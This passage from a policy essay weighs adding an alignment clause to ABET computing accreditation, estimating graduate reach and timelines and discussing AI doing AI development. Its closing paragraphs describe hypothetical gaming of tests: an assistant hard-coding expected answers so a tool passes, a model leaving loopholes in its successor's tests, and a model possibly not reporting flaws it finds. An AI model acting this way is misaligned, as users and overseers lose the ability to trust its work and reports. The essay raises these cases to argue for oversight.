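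Employers could make accreditation more worthwhile for Stanford. Fisher surveyed the industrial advisers of his department at California Polytechnic State University, and a majority of the 22 who replied thought it important or essential that new recruits have an accredited degree. Two-fifths said accreditation affected the salary they would offer. These advisers had chosen to help an accredited department, so they probably value accreditation more than most employers do. But if a few frontier developers asked applicants for an accredited degree, the leading departments would have a practical reason to seek accreditation.

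Postgraduate degrees are almost entirely outside the system. ABET has criteria for master's degrees in computing, which require at least 30 credit hours beyond the bachelor's level and include the same outcome on ethical judgement. But its 2025 statistics show no accredited master's degrees in computing, compared with 45 in engineering, so an alignment clause in the master's criteria would bind nobody at present. ABET's *Program Eligibility Requirements* exclude "certification, training, or doctoral programs", which also rules out coding bootcamps and courses that companies run for their staff. Some doctoral students must take research ethics training as a condition of federal grants, but nothing comparable covers master's students who pay their own fees.

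### How many people would act differently

Any estimate of the effect has to start with the share of practitioners who come from accredited degrees:

practitioners from accredited degrees × programmes that change their teaching × graduates who then act differently

If ABET added a clause on misaligned behaviour to its general criteria, the clause would cover every accredited computing degree. About 17% of people starting their first machine learning job at an ordinary American employer would have such a degree, assuming that two-thirds have a computing degree and a quarter of those degrees are accredited. This estimate is probably too high because it doesn't account for people who studied abroad or have no degree.

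A recent change to the same criteria gives some idea of the second share. Since 2019 ABET has required every computing degree to cover security and privacy, without saying how. Schilling read the course catalogues of his 81 accredited programmes and found that 43% required a course focused on security and 19% covered the subject in other required courses. For the remaining 38%, the catalogue did not show how students learned about security. Some of these programmes may teach it anyway, since catalogues go out of date and ABET's visitors see fuller evidence. The calculation uses 43%, though some of those programmes may have required a security course before 2019.

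Reviewers are unlikely to push that figure much higher. ABET's statistics for the latest round cover 129 full reviews of computing programmes. ABET passed 111 of the programmes without asking for follow-up and refused accreditation to none.

The third share is the hardest to estimate. In Cech and Finelli's survey, engineers with training in public welfare were 52% more likely than others to have acted on an ethical problem. If we assume that 20% of untrained engineers would check a model for cheating, the same relative increase would raise the figure to about 30% among trained engineers. The training would then have changed what about 10% of graduates do. This estimate is generous because the training may not have caused the whole difference.

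For frontier developers, the table assumes that 30% of new technical hires have an American bachelor's degree in computing and that 43% of those degrees are accredited, the same share as among leading departments (9 of 21). It also assumes that only a fifth of hires graduated recently enough to have studied under the clause. Frontier developers recruit many of their staff from one another, and Fortune (2026) describes elite researchers moving between rivals "at dizzying speed".

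| | First job at an ordinary employer | New hire at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Has an American computing degree | 67% | 30% (assumed) |
| That degree is accredited | 25% | 43% |
| Graduated under the clause | 100% | 20% (assumed) |
| Programme changed its teaching | 43% | 43% |
| Acts differently as a result | 10% (partly assumed) | 10% (partly assumed) |
| Result | 0.7% | 0.1% |

At an ordinary employer, the smallest factor is the share of students whose conduct the course changes. If it changed the conduct of half of them, the result would rise from about 7 newcomers in 1,000 to 36. A practised routine with reminders at work might achieve that, as I-PASS did for handovers, but a few lectures would not.

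At a frontier developer, coverage is the tighter limit. Multiplying the first three rows gives less than 3%, so even if the teaching changed every student's behaviour, it would affect fewer than 3 in 100 new hires.

These percentages describe new recruits, and the share of the whole workforce would be smaller for many years. If all 27,000 accredited computer science graduates each year went into machine learning, the same assumptions imply that about 1,200 of them would do something they otherwise would not have done. Even a small share can be a useful number of people, since one of them might catch a flaw in a product with millions of users.

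The clause would reach far fewer graduates if ABET put it only in the criteria for AI degrees. It would then cover at most the 73 or so universities with an AI major. If each of those majors were accredited and had 47 graduates a year, the median in Schilling's sample, they would produce about 3,400 graduates in total, or 3% of computing bachelor's degrees instead of 25%. The result for ordinary employers would fall to less than 1 in 1,000.

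### The calendar

The table takes the earliest review dates for the AI criteria and for a later clause on alignment, and adds a six-year review cycle and a four-year degree to each. ABET may already have approved the AI criteria.

| | AI criteria as drafted | Alignment clause, at the earliest |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 2027–28 | 2029–30 |
| Students who start that autumn graduate | 2031 | 2033 |
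| Last programmes have their first review under the rule | 2032–33 | 2034–35 |
| Students who start the following autumn graduate | 2037 | 2039 |

The last row applies to departments that change nothing until their review is over. Others would start early, as many did for EC2000. A keen computing department could put the material into a final-year course in 2029 and have its first trained graduates in 2030.

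New degrees may take longer. RIT, a university in Rochester, New York, started a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence in autumn 2026. ABET doesn't review a degree until someone has graduated from it, so if the first students take four years, the earliest review would be in 2030–31. Doctorates add to the delay. Someone who starts university in 2029 and then does a five-year doctorate would reach a frontier developer in 2038.

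Whether any of this is soon enough depends on how fast AI develops, and forecasts differ by decades. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. By this Legg means an AI agent that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. If it arrives by then, it will precede any final ABET vote on an alignment clause, which could come no earlier than autumn 2028.

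The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for a harder milestone, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2047. If those dates are right, the class of 2033 would work for 14 to 17 years before then, long enough to reach the jobs in which people approve training runs and releases.

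Both forecasts could be right, because Legg's milestone is easier to reach. The institute's panel also answered in April and May 2026, before Anthropic published its latest figures on the share of its own research that AI does.

A fixed syllabus would be risky even under a slow forecast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI, showing that the length of task models can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double twelve times during a four-year degree. That is too far ahead to extrapolate sensibly, but a course built around what models could do in a student's first year would probably be out of date by the fourth.

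### When AI systems do the development

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its work its Claude models now do. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, and TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that output per engineer has risen 45-fold. The company also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

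Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice matched the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

This trend will probably continue, because Anthropic is relying on it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, concludes that using AI to improve AI is the core of its business plan. By this account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

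When engineers wrote most of the code, many people had a chance to introduce a flawed reward or to notice one. As models take over that work, more depends on the people who choose what a model should be trained to do, set up the checks on it and decide whether to accept the results. There are fewer of them, and each is responsible for far more code than anyone could read. Training one of them in alignment could matter more than training a hundred junior programmers, and a calculation that counts everyone equally leaves out this difference. Most of the people in these roles graduated years ago, so changing degree requirements would not reach them. Training at work, with outside reviewers like those the nuclear industry uses, could reach them within a year or two.

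The models need some of the same competence. A model that writes the automatic tests for its successor can leave in the same loophole a careless engineer would. Its developer could give it systems with planted flaws, as a university might do with students, and see whether it finds them without a hint. The developer would also have to check whether the model reports what it finds. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that if AI develops its own successors with little human involvement, rare cases of misalignment could keep "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". A human supervisor who asks how a model got its score, and tests the answer, might stop such a problem early.

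AI tools have also widened the group of people who deploy software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding assistant between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically decided what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, and those who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction.

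An accountant who has never taken a computing course can now use an AI assistant to build a tool that sorts invoices. If the assistant makes the tool pass its tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the accountant may be the only person in a position to notice. ABET's computing criteria do not reach this accountant, however well they are written. The accountant's employer could require that the tool be tested on invoices the assistant has never seen, or the company that makes the assistant could build that check into the product.
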